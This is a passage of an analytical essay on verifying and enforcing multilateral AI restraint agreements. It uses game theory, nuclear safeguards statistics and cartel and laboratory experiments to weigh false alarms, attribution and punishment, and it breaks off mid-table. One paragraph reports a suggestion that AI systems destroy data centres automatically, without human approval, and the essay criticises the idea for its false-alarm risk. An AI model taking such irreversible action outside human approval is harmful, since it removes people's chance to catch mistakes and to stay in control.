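Statisticians call this the multiple-testing problem. If a test is wrong one time in fifty, a laboratory that runs it on fifty harmless chemicals should expect one of them to look dangerous. The usual remedy is to demand stronger evidence in each test. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable overall error rate by the number of tests. To keep A at 4 per cent among twenty states, inspectors would have to cut a from 2 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

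They would then miss more breaches. Suppose that cheating shifts a state's readings by two standard deviations and that the errors follow a bell curve. If inspectors hold A at 4 per cent, an agreement of any size lasts 25 years on average, with these results:

| Members | Complying states flagged (a) | Cheats caught in a year (b) | Largest g it deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 48% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 26% | 1.6 |
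| 20 | 0.2% | 19% | 1.2 |
| 50 | 0.08% | 13% | 0.8 |

The stricter standard helps on balance here, because twenty states can withstand a temptation of 1.2 instead of 0.74, and about thirty could keep the agreement if g is 1. But their governments would have to accept that inspectors miss four out of five cheats in any given year. That would be dangerous if a secret project needs only a year to succeed, as it does at the start of the pause in Gan's model.

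Better instruments would avoid this trade-off. Inspectors could catch 48 per cent of cheats among twenty states, with A still at 4 per cent, if they cut the measurement error by about 30 per cent, so that cheating shifted the readings by 2.8 standard deviations instead of 2. With the worldwide chip count, twenty states would have to cut the error by 90 per cent to do as well as two states.

If the errors were purely random, inspectors could get this improvement by taking twice as many readings in each state. But the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has long faced the same problem in nuclear plants, distinguishes random errors from systematic ones in its safeguards glossary. Repeated measurements average out random errors but not systematic ones, such as a power meter always reading 3 per cent too high.

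### How likely is a flagged state to be guilty?

Suppose that 1 per cent of states cheat in a given year. In 1,000 yearly inspections, there will be ten cheats, of which inspectors flag five. They will also flag about twenty of the 990 states that complied. Only five of the 25 flagged states are guilty, or 20 per cent, even though inspectors wrongly flag a complying state just one time in fifty. (In the model itself nobody cheats as long as deterrence works, so every flag is false. The 1 per cent allows for leaders who miscalculate.)

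The percentage of flags that are right depends on which states are members, not how many. If a strongly tempted state has a 10 per cent chance of cheating in a year, a flag on it is right 74 per cent of the time. If a state with little AI industry has a 0.1 per cent chance, a flag on it is right about 2 per cent of the time. Expanding an agreement beyond the United States and China would probably add many states like the second, and most flags on them would be mistakes. The stricter standard also helps here. If 1 per cent of states cheat, and inspectors flag 19 per cent of cheating states and 0.2 per cent of complying states, about half of all flags are right.

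Inspectors could in principle take each state's temptation to cheat into account. In *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, Listner, Canty and colleagues consider doing this for secret nuclear sites using Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability with new evidence. But they don't know how to obtain the starting probability that a given state is cheating. To avoid discriminating, inspectors would have to assume the same figure for every state, which Listner and colleagues admit hardly reflects reality. An AI inspectorate that required less evidence to accuse China than to accuse Canada might be statistically sound, but China would be unlikely to accept it.

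### When the errors don't simply add up

The first table gives every member the same 2 per cent risk of a false alarm, but the risk may differ between members, because much of the evidence comes from data centres and most members have few of them. Suppose instead that each state's risk is proportional to its computing power, and that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power, China has 15 per cent and sixteen other states share the rest. If the two large states alone have a false alarm in 4 per cent of years, adding the other sixteen raises this only to 4.4 per cent. The agreement would last 23 years instead of 25 and would still deter a temptation of about 3.

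This is probably the best reply to the worry about false alarms in large groups, but it covers only some kinds of evidence. A satellite photograph of a suspicious building or a defector's story about a secret laboratory can incriminate a state that has declared no data centres.

The errors may also be correlated across states. If a chip designer publishes the wrong power draw for a new chip, meters will show an unexplained surplus in every country that has bought it. With perfectly correlated errors, twenty states would have a false alarm in 2 per cent of years, the same as one state. If a shared cause accounts for half of the variance in each state's errors, the figure for twenty states is about 18 per cent, compared with 33 per cent when the errors are independent.

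A large membership helps when the readings share an error, because inspectors can remove most of that error by comparing each state with the average of the others. If half of the variance is shared, inspectors applying the strict standard to twenty states would catch about 45 per cent of cheats with this comparison, instead of 19 per cent. The comparison doesn't help with only two states, because a difference between their readings doesn't show which one is cheating.

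A second test can clear many of the states that the first one wrongly flagged. If inspectors repeat the test on every flagged state, with independent errors, they will confirm a false alarm about a given state in only 0.04 per cent of years, but they will also confirm only a quarter of real breaches. Twenty states could then keep the agreement for 125 years on average and withstand a temptation of 2.1. But if half of all false alarms have a cause that would also produce a false alarm in the second test, such as a badly calibrated meter, the agreement lasts only about five years.

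Different kinds of evidence are less likely to share a fault. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Suppose each layer wrongly flags a complying state in 2 per cent of years and catches half of all cheats. If a flag from any one layer ends the agreement, twenty states have a false alarm in 91 per cent of years, because inspectors are running 120 tests. If three layers have to agree, a false alarm happens about once in 330 years, and inspectors still catch two thirds of cheats. Twenty states would then have fewer false alarms and catch more cheats than two states that relied on a single test.

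That result depends heavily on the monitoring layers being independent. A legal but startling breakthrough could produce worried whistleblowers, awkward interviews and alarming intelligence reports at the same time. Sensors attached to declared chips would add little to the detection of a hidden data centre, so fewer layers could help to find one.

Even with perfect measurement, some alarms would come from real violations that no government intended. Suppose that in each state, a company trains a forbidden model without its government's knowledge in 1 per cent of years. If inspectors catch half of these cases, a group of twenty states will have at least one such alarm in about 10 per cent of years. If they catch all of them, the figure rises to 18 per cent. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, collective punishment fails in large groups because of this kind of noise, which comes from the players'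 own accidents.

The members could also suspend the agreement after an alarm instead of ending it. With twenty states and the original inspectors, a three-year suspension would leave them racing half the time, and the largest temptation they could withstand would fall from 0.74 to 0.44. Members that confined their response to the accused state would do better, since the other nineteen would keep their agreement after one state's false alarm.

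### What anybody has measured

The figures of 2 and 50 per cent are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI. Nuclear safeguards have a longer record, but most of the published figures are targets. Before the IAEA tests whether nuclear material is missing, it chooses a false alarm probability, generally a small value such as 1 per cent, to limit the false leads it has to investigate. When it decides how many items to check, it commonly aims for a 20, 50 or 90 per cent chance of detection. It warns that the rate achieved may be lower, because the measurement may fail to identify a defective item.

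If each test has a 1 per cent false alarm rate, an inspectorate that ran a hundred independent tests a year would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The agency can tolerate this because it responds to a statistical discrepancy by investigating.

According to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed the first numbers for the targets in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning, and the agency accepted them as such. He argues that inspectors could miss large diversions at reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel, because operators there cannot account for 0.5 to 1 per cent of the plutonium. At a small plant that handles 80 tonnes of fuel a year, that is 4 to 8 kilograms, and the agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. Cochran thinks a state with a large plant could divert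 that much in about a month without being caught.

Researchers can estimate how well inspectors perform at declared sites. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation*, by a team from the IAEA and American institutions, does this by simulating inspections with typical data and realistic measurement errors. Listner and colleagues call the same task unsolved for undeclared sites. They consider assuming that inspectors would miss 10 per cent of secret facilities, by analogy with declared ones, but nobody could check whether that was right. They also consider counting past successes and failures, but few violations are known, and a breach that inspectors missed enters the record only if somebody discovers it later.

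Estimates for AI are rougher still. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, finds that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which leaves about a million chips unaccounted for. The survey concludes that hiding a data centre with the power of 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but nobody can rule it out with full confidence. How small a site must be to escape detection depends on the capabilities of intelligence agencies, which are hard to estimate from public information.

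Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, cites Bloomberg reporting that suggests a Singaporean cloud company has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported. Under a restraint agreement, a gap like that could bring an accusation against Malaysia or Singapore, whether the chips had gone to a secret project or were sitting in a warehouse. One case isn't enough to estimate the rate of false alarms, because nobody knows how many similar gaps have innocent explanations.

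Trials could supply some of the missing numbers. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and exercises in which experts try to defeat the verification methods, many of which nobody has yet built or tested under pressure. Scher and Thiergart expect most methods to need years of research before anyone can use them. Tests on cooperative data centres could measure how often a meter raises a false alarm, but they would be less useful for estimating how often a determined government escapes detection.

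Estimating a from the agreement's own inspections would take too long. Inspectors would need about 150 inspections without a false alarm to be 95 per cent confident that a was below 2 per cent. With twenty members each inspected yearly, that would take seven and a half years. If a were 2 per cent and any flag ended the agreement, the agreement would probably have collapsed by then.

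## Whom should the others punish when a breach cannot be attributed?

Agreements among twenty states did badly in the last calculations mainly because a flag on any one state sent all of them back to racing. Suppose instead that only the flagged state loses the benefits of the agreement, for good, and the other nineteen carry on as before. A false alarm about somebody else then costs a state nothing, so it only has to think about its own inspections. It has a 2 per cent chance of losing everything this year if it complies and a 50 per cent chance if it cheats. The largest temptation that this threat deters is

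δ(b − a)/(1 − δ(1 − a)) = 3.66,

whether the agreement has two members or two hundred. When an alarm sends everybody back to racing, the limit is 3.12 for two states and 0.74 for twenty.

Inspectors still wrongly flag at least one of twenty complying states about once every three years. A wrongly flagged state is punished unjustly, but the agreement continues. Permanent exclusion would gradually shrink the membership, and a shorter exclusion still deters a temptation of 1. The table compares four responses among twenty states.

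| Response to a flag | Largest g it deters | What happens if everybody complies |
|---|---|---|
| All race for good | 0.74 | The agreement ends after about 3 years |
| All race for three years | 0.44 | The members race about half the time |
| The flagged state loses its benefits for good | 3.66 | About 12 of the 20 remain after 25 years |
| The flagged state loses its benefits for three years | 1.12 | About one state is out at any time |

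The rows for targeted punishment assume that the other states lose nothing when a member is excluded. Whether that holds depends on the member. If Malaysia lost its access to AI chips, it could not race for long, and the rest could keep restraining themselves. If the United States lost its benefits and responded by racing with three quarters of the world's compute, restraint by the other nineteen would achieve little. A punishment is targeted only if it also keeps the punished state from racing, which is much easier to arrange for the smaller members than for the two states that matter most.

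### Telling one state's cheating from another's

Members can punish the culprit alone if their evidence distinguishes one state's cheating from another's. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin made this condition precise in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (1994). Roughly, cheating by one player must change the probabilities of the possible signals differently from cheating by any other player. If that holds, and the signals also respond to each player's own choices, sufficiently patient players can do almost as well as they could with perfect evidence. The signals can often be wrong, as long as the pattern of errors depends on who cheated.

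The market price in Green and Porter's model fails the condition, because it falls by the same amount whichever firm overproduces. The worldwide chip count fails it too if every state would hide the same number of chips.

Even a weak clue about who cheated can make a large difference. Suppose two states are monitored by a chip count that raises an alarm in 4 per cent of years if both comply and in 60 per cent if one cheats. After each alarm, investigators trace the smuggling routes. If one state cheated, the routes point to it three times out of four. If neither did, they are equally likely to point to either state. Whichever state they point to must pay the other a fine.

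A cheat pays the fine in 45 per cent of years and receives it in 15 per cent, so it loses 30 per cent of the fine on average. To deter a temptation of 1, the fine must be worth about 3.3 years of the agreement's benefits. Two complying states each pay the fine as often as they receive it, so neither loses from false alarms on average. In the earlier pact between two states, where every alarm led to racing, false alarms reduced the pact's value to each side by about a twelfth.

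If the clue is right only 60 per cent of the time, the fine has to rise to about 8.3. At δ = 0.9, the pact's future is worth 9 to a state, so it would still rather pay the fine than see the pact collapse. If the clue were much weaker, the necessary fine would exceed what a state would pay.

### Making those who exceed their share pay the rest

*Collusion under monitoring of sales* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2007) studies a cartel that works in much this way. Its members set their prices in secret but can see how much each has sold. Total demand is fixed, and chance affects which firm each customer chooses.

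They first found that the threat of a general price war cannot keep such a cartel's prices above the competitive level, however patient the firms are. If two firms start a war whenever either sells more than 70 per cent of the total, a firm that cuts its price slightly makes its own share more likely to pass 70 per cent and its rival's less likely to. For small price cuts the two effects cancel exactly, so cheating doesn't make a war any more likely and the threat doesn't deter it. The same is true with more than two firms.

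The cartel can succeed if each firm pays a fee for every unit it sells and the others share the money equally. Selling a unit then costs a firm the fee plus its share of the fee a rival would have paid for selling that unit. For each sale to cost 10 in total, the fee must be 5 with two firms and 9.5 with twenty. This leaves firms little to gain from an extra sale, so they keep their prices up. Nobody has to decide whether a firm with high sales cheated or was lucky, and the payments stay inside the cartel, whereas a price war destroys profits.

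The members start a price war only if a firm refuses to pay. They can all see a refusal and cannot mistake it for bad luck, so a false alarm never starts a war. Adding members still causes some difficulty. A firm that happened to win every customer would owe a great deal, and its share of future profits would be smaller in a larger cartel, so it would have to be more patient to be willing to pay.

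Several real cartels made such payments, usually through purchases between members, as in the lysine cartel. Harrington and Skrzypacz list the makers of citric acid, graphite electrodes, and vitamins A and E as examples. The citric acid producers hired an international accounting firm to audit their sales reports. Reliable reports matter a great deal, but the model assumes that firms cannot falsify them.

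States could adapt this to small discrepancies. Each member might pay into a fund for every unit of unexplained electricity use at its data centres, and the others would share the money. If the meters were as likely to read too high as too low, and members received credit for low readings, complying states would roughly break even over time. The twenty governments in the opening example could charge the state for the extra tenth of electricity without accusing it of a breach.

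A fee would probably not deter a project that might bring lasting dominance, because no fund could compensate the others for that dominance. The fee would also give every other member a financial interest in finding discrepancies, so the members would need inspectors whom none of them controlled.

### The case for punishing everybody

If the evidence gives no clue to which state cheated, collective punishment has the clear advantage that it certainly reaches the cheat. In the earlier example, the forbidden project needs 100,000 chips whichever state runs it. If each alarm from the chip count ends the agreement, twenty states can deter a temptation of up to 3.7, just as two can. If they instead exclude one state at random, they will usually punish an innocent one, and the limit falls to about 0.25.

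Punishing a list of suspects can work better than either. Suppose investigators can narrow the suspects to five states and the members exclude all five. If the list always includes the cheat, the members can deter a temptation of 4.9, which is more than under collective punishment because a complying state now suffers from only a quarter of the false alarms. The list has to include the cheat about three times out of four to match collective punishment. But four innocent states would be excluded along with each cheat, and all five would be innocent after a false alarm.

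Collective punishment also becomes harder to sustain as members are added if a cheat can take everything the others share. Harrington and Skrzypacz analyse a case where the firm with the lowest price wins every customer, and the cartel ends for good once any firm makes all the sales. That can also happen by chance when prices are equal. With a discount factor of 0.9, two firms can sustain the cartel if the chance of such an accident is at most 44 per cent in each period. The limit falls to 11 per cent for five firms and zero for ten.

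One objection to collective punishment is that nineteen innocent states suffer for what one may have done. Each of them knows that it complied, so they would feel little obligation to carry out the punishment.

A state that wants the agreement to end could also exploit a rule that releases every member after a single unexplained alarm. It could plant misleading evidence or commit a minor breach, and the others would then dissolve the agreement for it. This would be much easier than leaving openly. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a withdrawing state must give twelve months' notice and, before leaving, surrender its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. The more members there are, the more likely it is that at least one would want a way out.

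### Punishment that spreads

Collective punishment can also happen without a joint decision. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), Michihiro Kandori modelled a community whose members meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. They do not recognise each other and know only what has happened to them. Anyone who is cheated starts cheating everyone they meet, and their victims do the same. In a community of twenty, one act of cheating would spread to nearly everybody in about six rounds. A sufficiently patient player therefore does not cheat, because others would soon be cheating it too.

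The threat works without attribution, but one mistake can destroy cooperation throughout the community. The threat may also not be credible, because a victim who keeps cooperating slows the spread of defection and keeps some of the benefits of cooperation for longer. Kandori's result therefore requires that players lose enough by cooperating with a cheat.

Glenn Ellison found a less fragile version in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994). His players all see a random public event, such as a coin toss, and can use it to stop punishing at the same time. Cooperation can then survive small amounts of noise with little loss to the players.

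Governments know whom they are dealing with, so the model doesn't fit them closely. But something similar could happen if they kept their evidence to themselves. Japan might quietly resume forbidden research because of an intelligence report, South Korea might notice and do the same, and other members might never learn what had started it. A date on which all members agreed to resume restraint could serve the same purpose as Ellison's coin toss.

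### Starting with a small penalty

A middle course between punishing one state severely and punishing everybody is to respond mildly at first and increase the penalty if the breaches continue. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found this pattern in *Governing the Commons* (1990), a study of communities that had long shared pastures, forests, fisheries or irrigation water. Most of the durable ones gave first offenders light penalties and took into account the seriousness and circumstances of the offence. In some Japanese villages, a guard could demand cash and sake from anyone caught in the common forest out of season.

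Small penalties work well when evidence is imperfect because punishing the wrong person does little harm. An innocent villager who is fined a bottle of sake is unlikely to give up on the village's rules. Offenders also learn from the penalty that people are watching, and everybody else is reassured that others do not break the rules freely.

This is hard to apply to AI because a small first penalty deters only if the first offence gains little. With the inspection figures used earlier, deterring a temptation of 0.1, the size a villager faces, takes a penalty worth about a fifth of a year's benefits, while a temptation of 1 takes more than two years' worth. A government that needed only one year of secret training would not be deterred by a severe penalty for a second offence.

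Graduated responses are more promising as a way to find the culprit. After an unexplained gap in the chip count, the members could require every state to account for all its chips, which would be a small burden. Complying states could mostly clear themselves. The members would suspect those that couldn't or wouldn't, but would punish a state only on strong evidence. Suppose such an audit identifies the cheat half the time and never convicts an innocent state. If the members then exclude the culprit for good, they can deter a temptation of about 2.7 (leaving aside the cost of the audits), and no false alarm ends the agreement.

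### Responses in the AI proposals

The draft by Scher and colleagues follows a similar sequence. Any member can raise a concern about another, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the complaining state can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. Once the council approves, the host must open the site within 24 hours.

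If the council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, it can also recommend what the draft calls protective actions, which range from seizing chips and sabotaging AI projects to military strikes on AI hardware. A state that takes such an action must publicly state its purpose and what would end it, and the council can penalise a state that misuses the power. The other members promise not to retaliate.

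All these measures target a particular state, but the draft also makes attribution somewhat less important by spreading responsibility across every government involved. Members must not fund, host, supervise or supply prohibited research. If a company in one country hires an engineer in a second to run chips in a third, each of the three governments must stop its own part. Inspectors who found the site would then know of at least one government that had failed in its duty, even if they never learned who ordered the work.

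The procedure is weakest against the United States and China. A challenge inspection needs a consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members are those two states, and the article on inspections makes no exception for a council member under suspicion, so China could apparently block an inspection of a Chinese site. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that no agreement can stop a state from taking action it considers necessary for its security. The draft provides something like a legal process against a smaller member, but enforcement between the two largest depends much more on what each is willing to do to the other.

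Besides escalating responses to ambiguous findings, the report by Baker and colleagues suggests two safeguards. Several parties should have to approve an enforcement action, particularly if the devices that monitor chips can also switch them off. And if a state refuses to cooperate with verification, the others could presume that it is hiding a violation, or treat the refusal as a violation in itself. As with the cartel member that refuses to pay, the others can then respond to a refusal they can observe, even though they may never be able to establish whether the state was hiding anything.

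The builders, maintenance workers and chip suppliers of a secret data centre would know about it, as would the researchers who used it. Any of them could identify the government behind the project, which a statistical gap in the chip count would not reveal.

### Which punishments can members aim?

An embargo on chips can target one state, but it acts slowly. Chips last for a few years, so the state could finish a training run on those it already has. To preserve the threat of an embargo, the draft by Scher and colleagues treats the sale of chips to members more leniently than the sale of chipmaking machines. Otherwise a country could join, build its own chip industry, and leave once an embargo could no longer do it much harm.

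Withdrawing shared benefits works faster when the benefit is permission to run chips. The draft lets verifiers use devices that can disable chips remotely, and it requires operators to power chips down when nobody can adequately verify how the chips are being used. Shutting down chips is easier to defend than most responses to a doubtful alarm because it stops the suspected activity and inspectors can reverse it once the state has cleared itself, but it doesn't reach undeclared chips.

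Sabotage can reach undeclared sites and stop a project before it finishes. But it creates a second attribution problem, because the victim may not know who attacked it and may retaliate against the wrong state. Sabotage also needs much stronger evidence than a temporary shutdown does, because members cannot undo the damage if the accusation was false. The states most likely to run a dangerous project are also the best able to strike back.

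### Reversing progress if the deal collapses

Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, the main response to a breach is to destroy computing power. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from the research organisation Forethought, explains why the plan needs this response. The plan halts progress in AI software around 2030 but lets countries keep adding chips, and by 2033 the world would have about a hundred times as much compute. If the deal collapsed then, the race to superintelligence would run about 25 times faster than if there had never been a deal. In the repeated game, a return to racing would therefore leave the members with less than the 0 they started with.

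To prevent this, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other to keep working. A country that detected a breach would stop the messages and destroy the cheat's data centres, and the cheat could do the same in return.

Forethought doubts that a government would carry out a threat to destroy a violator's data centres. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in retaliation, or it could keep its own and race. Destruction would also worsen China's relative position. By 2040 China would have more than half as much compute as the United States, but if both lost their data centres, they would be left with the older chips they had in storage, and China would have only a tenth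 as many of those. The threat of retaliation would therefore deter the country meant to punish the breach.

More members make the problem worse. If Europe caught up in AI, some of its data centres would presumably be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. Neither power could then disable all of them by itself. The United States would have to trust China to disable its share, and China and Europe could break the deal together.

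Forethought suggests that AI systems could carry out the destruction without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more credible but remove the last chance to catch a false alarm. At the two-state example's false-alarm rate of 4 per cent a year, an automatic system would have about a one in three chance of destroying both countries' data centres by mistake within ten years.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, another critique, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach this point, beyond the two leaders bargaining and threatening each other. In the discussion below it, the critic adds that a country whose economy depended less on AI chips might trigger the destruction deliberately, to gain on its rival. A reply from the plan's side says its creators had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. The encrypted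 messages might be part of such a design. A country could stop sending them to a single suspicious site for a few days, and resume if inspectors found nothing. The other country might do the same, but neither would have destroyed anything.

### Who pays for the punishment?

Punishing a state also harms or endangers the punishers. An embargo loses them sales, and sabotage risks war. In a pact between two states, the victim knows that nobody else will punish the breach, but in a pact among twenty, each state can hope that another will do it instead.

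The sociologist Andreas Diekmann called a simple version of this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose one state is enough to punish a cheat, the state that punishes loses 0.3 by doing so, and every complying member gains 1 if anyone punishes. In a pact between two states, the victim certainly acts. With more members, each would prefer to leave it to another, and if they choose independently, each acts with some probability in equilibrium. With three members, there is a 9 per cent chance that neither complying state acts. With twenty, each of the nineteen complying states acts only about 6 or 7 per cent of the time, and there is a 28 per cent chance that nobody does.

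The cost of a chip embargo would fall unevenly. The Netherlands could badly damage a state's chip industry by stopping sales of ASML's machines, but ASML, a Dutch company, would lose the revenue while all the members benefited. The other members could agree in advance to compensate ASML. Members could also make permission to run chips expire every month unless they renewed it, so that they could punish a state just by not renewing its permission.

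Members can also reward the punishers. The Japanese guards had a reason to patrol the forest because they could keep what they collected, and cartel members have a reason to insist on payments they will receive. Among states, such rewards would encourage false accusations as well as true ones. The draft by Scher and colleagues relies more on self-interest, since a government that feared superintelligence would want to stop a dangerous project even if it had to act alone. The United States and China would probably have that motive towards each other, but they would have less reason to quarrel with a useful ally that had let a few thousand chips go missing.

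## What do laboratory games show about group size and noise?

The thresholds calculated so far assume that governments work out exactly what they would lose by cheating. Economists have run many of the same games with people, mostly students playing for small sums, and the results differ from the theory. Groups of four or more often fail to cooperate when cooperation is possible in theory, unless they can talk to each other. Pairs often cooperate even when the evidence of what the other player did is so poor that the theory predicts they will give up.

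### Markets with two to six firms

Much of the evidence on group size comes from laboratory markets in which each player runs a firm and chooses how much to produce, as in the quantity-setting cartels described earlier. *Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) compared markets with two to five firms. Pairs colluded to some extent, trios tended to produce about as much as firms would under ordinary competition, and groups of four or five typically produced at least that much. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* cites several other experiments in which smaller groups also colluded more, as long as the players could neither communicate nor punish each other directly.

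Communication changes this result. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, put 180 people into markets of two, four or six firms. Participants played 24 rounds with the same rivals, and after each round they saw exactly what every firm had produced. In half of the markets, players could type messages to each other before choosing, for a minute in the first round and 30 seconds in each later one, but they could not enforce any agreement they made.

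The table shows the firms' combined profit as a share of what a monopolist would earn.

| | 2 firms | 4 firms | 6 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition, in theory | 89% | 64% | 49% |
| Players who could not talk | 92% | 63% | 40% |
| Players who could talk | 99% | 97% | 94% |

The silent groups of four did no better than competing firms, and the silent groups of six did worse, though in theory both could have colluded. By the formula given earlier for firms that choose their output, a cartel of six needs a discount factor of at least 0.67. The game lasted at least 20 rounds and then continued with a probability of 5/6 after each one, which works like a discount factor of 0.83. Since a cartel could have made cheating unprofitable, the larger groups probably failed because they had trouble settling on a common plan and trusting each other to follow it.

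The messages support this explanation. Pairs often mentioned the number 25, groups of four mentioned 12, and groups of six mentioned 8, which are roughly the amounts each player should produce to maximise joint profit. Players in groups of six also referred to each other by letter more often, and Fonseca and colleagues suspect that they were reprimanding somebody for producing too much. Repeated-game theory doesn't explain well why such talk helps, because an unenforceable promise doesn't change the profit from cheating.

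Talking also helped larger groups more, raising the firms' combined profit by 168 units of the experiment's currency with two firms, 841 with four and 1,308 with six. Two states might manage some restraint without a treaty by watching and imitating each other, but twenty would probably need an explicit agreement to achieve any restraint.

The result for six firms is less certain than it appears in the table. Firms could communicate in only six of the six-firm markets, and these settled on the best joint output in 49 per cent of rounds, compared with 63 per cent for pairs and 67 per cent for groups of four. Three of the six overproduced by at least a tenth on average, while no smaller group that could communicate did. These differences may be due to chance, but a moderate effect of group size could easily go undetected in so few markets.

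Talking helped large groups much less in markets where firms set prices. Fonseca and Normann tested such markets in 2012 with two, four, six and eight firms, and found that cooperation broke down as the number grew, even when players could talk. The difference between the two experiments is in the direction theory predicts, since the theoretical thresholds rise faster with membership under price competition, where a cheat takes the whole prize. If governments see superintelligence as a prize for whoever builds it first, price-setting markets are the closer comparison, and regular summits among twenty states might not be enough.

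Players in silent markets may also need more time to learn to collude than most experiments allow. Daniel Friedman and colleagues (2015) had pairs and trios play for 1,200 rounds. The players were very competitive for the first 25 to 50 rounds, then slowly learned to collude. A restraint agreement with yearly inspections would end long before states had that many rounds to learn.

### When each contribution helps everybody

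Restraint that makes every other state safer resembles a contribution to a public good, which benefits everybody whether or not they contribute. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, studied such contributions among 1,908 students in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. In each of ten rounds, each player divided 50 tokens between a private account and a group account. A token in the private account paid its owner one cent. In one version, a token in the group account paid every member, including the contributor, 0.3 cents. Contributing a token therefore cost the player a net 0.7 cents, but in a group of 100 it earned the group 30 cents in total.

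Groups of 40 and 100 contributed a larger share of their tokens than groups of 4 and 10, but group size made no clear difference when the return was 0.75 cents per person. Most players earned extra credit for a university course instead of money, and a round could last several days. But three groups of 40 who played for cash in a single session contributed more than those who played for credit.

The large groups did well partly because each token was worth more to the group as a whole. Isaac and colleagues also tested groups of 40 with a return of only 0.03 cents per person. A token was then worth 1.2 cents to the whole group, the same as in a group of four with a return of 0.3 cents per person. Contributions in these large groups fell steeply over the ten rounds, to the low levels seen in the groups of four. *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988), which reports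 an earlier experiment with groups of four and ten, also found that larger groups did worse when the return to each person shrank.

This agrees with the earlier calculations for states that make each other safer, where adding members helped as long as each new member added as much safety as the previous ones.

Players in these experiments saw only the group's total contribution, much as governments would see only a worldwide count of missing chips, and had no way to punish anyone. Contributions fell slowly, and more slowly when the end was further off. In two groups of ten that played 40 rounds, they fell from about 58 per cent of tokens to 7 per cent. In one group that played 60 rounds, they fell from 51 to 19 per cent. Theory predicts that nobody would contribute in any round, because everyone knew which round was the last. The gradual decline gives some support to Oye's view that the problem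 of a known last round matters little among states.

The average contribution can look adequate even when many members contribute nothing. In the last round, nearly two fifths of the players in groups of 100 put no tokens in the group account. Many of them had missed the deadline, which the experimenters counted as contributing nothing. A fund for public parks could still work with that many people giving nothing, but a ban on superintelligence would fail if a single project anywhere were enough to end its benefits.

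Few experiments use as many participants as a realistic restraint agreement would have member states. Artinger and Vulkan (2016), in *Does Group Size Matter for Behavior in Online Trust Dilemmas?*, report that 97 per cent of studies on cooperation used groups of two to ten people, and more than half of those studied only pairs. In their own online experiment, with groups of 4 to 100, the overall level of cooperation hardly changed with group size.

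### Cooperation among strangers

Large groups do worse when their members can't keep track of each other. *Money and Trust among Strangers* (Camera, Casari and Bigoni, 2013) studied students in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 32. In each round, a computer paired the members of each group at random, and one member of each pair could give up some earnings to help the other. In groups of more than two, players didn't know whom they had met, so they could not deliberately return a favour to the person who had done it.

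About 46 per cent of the players who could help did so. Cooperation fell as the groups grew, even though Camera and colleagues kept the payoffs and the quality of monitoring the same for every group size. They offer two explanations. In a pair, the person you help today can always help you tomorrow, but in a group of 32 the chance of meeting the same person twice in a row is 3.2 per cent. Larger groups are also more varied, so their members are less likely to settle on the same rule of behaviour.

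The first explanation has little bearing on states, which know whom they are dealing with, but the second seems more relevant. If three of twenty governments thought one unexplained meter reading justified resuming research, and the other seventeen would wait for a second reading, the seventeen might see the three as cheats.

In *Partners or Strangers?*, Bigoni, Camera and Casari (2019) let people choose between a fixed partner and a larger group in which they could earn more. Players were reluctant to join the larger groups, and cooperation collapsed in those that formed. It recovered only where the players developed a stable system of money. The money was a worthless token that players gave in return for help. A person holding one had probably helped someone else, so strangers could rely on the token without knowing the person's history.

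But tokens also made players less willing to help for nothing. In the half of the 2013 experiment's sessions that included tokens, players mostly helped only in exchange for one, and they helped just 14 per cent of the time when the other person had none to give. Paying a fee for each discrepancy might similarly lead governments to see a small breach as something they had paid for.

### Noise between two players

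Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009) ran the closest laboratory counterpart to the two-state pact in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*. Pairs of American students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma that had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, so δ was 0.9. Each player earned 25 points a round if both cooperated and 16 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 28 and the other player earned 15. Cheating on a cooperating partner therefore gained a player 3 points, while mutual cooperation paid each player 9 points more than mutual defection, so the temptation, g, was one third.

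Aoyagi and Fréchette had about 240 students play a cooperation game in pairs. Players could not see each other's choices, but both saw the same number, which was 20 if both cooperated, 18 if one defected and 16 if both did, plus a random error that averaged zero. The researchers varied the size of this error. They also ran one version with no number, and another in which players saw every choice but changed partners after each round, so they had no future rounds together.

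The table shows what share of the possible gain from cooperation players could in theory have earned under the best agreement that treats both alike, and what share they actually earned.

| Version | Shift in the signal when one player cheats | Best in theory | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | Perfectly clear | 100% | 85% |
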